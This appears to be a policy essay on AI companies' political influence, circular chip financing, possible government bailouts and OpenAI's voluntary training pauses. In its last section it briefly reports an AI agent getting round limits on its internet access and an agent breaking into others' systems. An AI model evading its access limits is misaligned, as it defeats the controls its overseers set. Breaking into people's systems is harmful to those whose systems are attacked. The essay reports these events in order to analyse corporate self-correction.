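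### Evidence of capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems politicians discuss), 13 direct advocacy, 10 influence over academic research and 9 control of information. The experts worried mostly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. The study collected a small group's opinions before the recent elections and court cases, so it is more useful as a list of what to look for than as proof that capture had happened.

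Some later events fit that list. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, including 225,000 for Tencent and Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

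The decision meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since Nvidia wanted it and worked to get it. People dispute whether it harmed the public, because officials could honestly believe that selling chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The congressional investigations Democrats have promised may produce internal documents like those that settled the question for Fannie Mae.

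But AI companies have failed to stop a good deal of regulation. Since January 2026, California's law on frontier models has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, won a seat in Congress in November. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

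The evidence on the FTC is mixed. An official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, two months after it had proposed to limit state AI laws. A captured agency would probably not investigate the companies that had captured it, unless it expected to find nothing. The FTC may simply want to be the main regulator. Industry influence on American policy is easy to find, but the evidence so far does not show general capture.

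### Money that goes in a circle

AI companies' deals with their suppliers are another source of influence, besides customers and political donations. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined 14 large deals of this kind made since 2023. They involved about $300 billion in share purchases, $650 billion in debt and $1.4 trillion in promises of future business, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*. These amounts measure different things, so their sum would be meaningless.

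The financing is circular because much of the money returns to the company that provided it. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer and guarantees $5 billion of its loans, and the developer promises to buy $30 billion of chips. If the developer does well, the chipmaker profits as shareholder and supplier. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses the shares, has to repay the loans and never sells most of the chips. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk" because the losses come at the same time.

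The investing companies are mostly in good financial health, but the IMF found that a handful of recipients account for most of the money. It also considered a scenario, not a forecast, in which AI investment goes into reverse. World output could be 0.4% lower by 2028, investment 1.3% lower and consumption 0.6% lower. In April the IMF had called the effect of circular financing on financial stability "modest currently". In its October tests, banks would "remain broadly resilient" even if an AI crash coincided with higher inflation and an energy shock (Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*).

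An economic loss of 0.4% would be unpleasant but much milder than the 2008 crisis. The IMF added that heavy borrowing by investors could make a fall worse by forcing them to sell. Athanasios Vamvakidis, an IMF official, told a press briefing that the present calm was "not necessarily safety", according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

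### What lenders believed in November

Investors became much more nervous in November. CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI and has about $50 billion of debt, was among the companies worst affected. Insuring its debt against default cost 1,314 basis points, or about $1.3 million a year for every $10 million of debt, according to a Reuters report that Horowitz cites in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*. The cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, reached a record.

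These prices help show whether lenders expect a rescue. If they thought the government would repay CoreWeave's debts, insurance against default would be cheap, as borrowing was for Fannie Mae. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a price of 1,314 basis points implies roughly a one in five chance of default each year. This overstates the danger somewhat, because insurers also charge for taking the risk. Lenders evidently do not count on the government to rescue CoreWeave, though they may think differently about larger companies.

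In a hypothetical scenario, Nvidia's chief executive resigns on 12 November over a personal scandal, and the company loses about $1 trillion in market value within days. The US president and vice president press the directors to bring him back, and they do so by 23 November.

Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, said that Huang and Nvidia had "officially been deemed too big to fail", and Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’* says critics saw Trump's intervention as the industry's first bailout. This is a loose use of "bailout", because Nvidia was in no danger of bankruptcy and received no public money. But Nvidia alone had made up 8% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so its fall reduced the retirement savings of tens of millions of people. The White House intervened in how a private company was run after its shares had fallen sharply, and the president had a personal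 interest because he owned Nvidia shares.

### What a rescue could mean

A government might rescue an AI company by lending it money, buying its shares or guaranteeing its debts. It could also let the company fail but keep its models running for the people who rely on them. Or it could protect the company from regulation and lawsuits, which would help it without taxpayers paying anything. People who argue about AI bailouts often treat these measures as the same, although they have very different effects on correction.

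Rescue money paid to a company protects its owners and lenders from their own mistakes. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested in November 2025 that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI infrastructure. After an outcry, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one, and Altman also denied wanting government guarantees for its data centres. The Blaze Media column questions the denial because OpenAI had also urged the government to offer "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" for America's AI industrial base. Helping to build factories or power equipment is different from paying OpenAI's debts, though OpenAI would have benefited from both.

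In 2026 the idea of public ownership replaced that of a backstop. OpenAI offered the government 5% of its shares, according to Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), and OpenAI and others discussed a fund to give citizens a share of the industry's profits. Trump also suggested a government stake in Nvidia, according to Horowitz.

If OpenAI becomes very profitable, a public stake would spread some of the gains to people who may lose work because of it. But the government would also lose money if it corrected the company. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake is worth about $62 billion on paper, and a strict rule that halved the company's value would cost the public about $31 billion. It is uncertain whether this would influence regulators, but Fannie Mae shows how well a company can use the belief that its profits help ordinary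 voters.

Keeping the models running would not require saving the shareholders. A trained model is a set of computer files, which another company could buy and run if it had enough chips. American bankruptcy law also lets a company keep operating while a court deals with its debts, as Purdue Pharma did for more than six years. However, few buyers could supply computing power for a billion weekly users at short notice. A government that wanted to make rescue unnecessary could require large developers to plan for such a transfer, as regulators require large banks to plan for their own failure.

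Protection from regulation may be the form of rescue most attractive to politicians, because its costs do not appear in a budget. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call this a "covert bailout", a term from the law professor Cheryl Block. They apply it both to a bill that would make data centres easier to build and to a White House request on 12 November that agencies limit companies' liability for cyber incidents. The bill is a doubtful example, since a company can go bankrupt however easily it gets a building permit. Limits on liability are a better one. If an AI agent damages someone's systems and the victim cannot recover their losses, the developer has less reason to prevent the next attack.

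### Who expects a rescue, and who would forbid one

Horowitz, a conservative columnist, fears a taxpayer-funded rescue in 2027 because the government already treats the industry as essential for competing with China. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a research centre at Vanderbilt University, thinks a crash is plausible and wants lawmakers to prepare for it now. In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, he told Hendrix (2026) that the industry has a "basic math problem" because companies plan to invest trillions of dollars by 2030, but revenue is still far lower. He accepts that he could be wrong if businesses adopt AI quickly enough.

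David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued in November 2025 that no rescue would be needed. He said the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, so if one failed, others would take its place. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, which gives his argument some support. But his argument depends on companies failing one at a time. If a crash began with doubts about the whole industry, the rivals might be in trouble too, and circular financing makes this more likely.

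On 29 October Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, introduced a resolution against rescuing AI companies. It would rule out emergency loans and public investment, and would send help to workers and pensioners instead. Senator Adam Schiff made a similar case in November in the *Wall Street Journal* article *No AI Company Is Too Big to Fail*. He pointed out that the industry's spare cash was declining while it borrowed through special-purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to hold debt. He planned a Senate resolution, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026).

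Some conservatives agree with him. Townhall, which usually attacks Democrats, published a column calling the House resolution the right position and urging Republicans to adopt it. This agreement makes a rescue of shareholders less likely while the markets are calm.

A congressional resolution would be much weaker protection in a crisis. The House resolution is not binding, and Schiff's would only declare what Congress ought to do. Investors in Fannie Mae ignored stronger disclaimers, and the rescue proved them right. Following the IMF's advice to limit excessive borrowing and disclose the links between companies would do more than another resolution, because it would reduce the damage from a failure.

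### OpenAI's pauses, and the pressure against them

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards after the break-in at Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access. It then cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

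No law forced OpenAI to do this, and according to Business Today, Altman said in September that safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". The pauses are therefore evidence that an influential company can correct itself. They also came at a good time commercially, because OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the quarter ending in September.

Business has since become harder for OpenAI. It ended November with annualised revenue nearly 20% below its own forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* article based on unnamed sources. The sources blamed the slowdown largely on the weak reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2, and not on the pauses. But if OpenAI loses sales when one model disappoints, withholding the next will be costly. Investors have become more worried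 about its finances, and it recently had to accept a smaller funding round at a lower valuation than it had wanted.

Anthropic faces the same conflict. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow the development of advanced models, and six weeks later his company told investors that its commitments depended on growth. Its seven founders will keep just over half of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust can appoint most of the board. Its leaders could therefore resist shareholders who objected to a pause, but they would still have to pay for the data centres.

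Both companies also risk losing customers to each other. A pause by one is safer if the others pause too, but each has a reason to continue once its rivals have stopped. Clarke described this competition, which persists even when a company has good intentions.

OpenAI's pauses also dealt with failures that threatened the company itself. An agent that breaks into other people's systems exposes its developer to lawsuits and investigations, so pausing served both safety and long-term profit. Facebook faced a harder choice in 2020, when limiting the spread of false content might have reduced engagement. A comparable test for an AI company would be a profitable, popular model whose faults mostly harmed people other than its customers.
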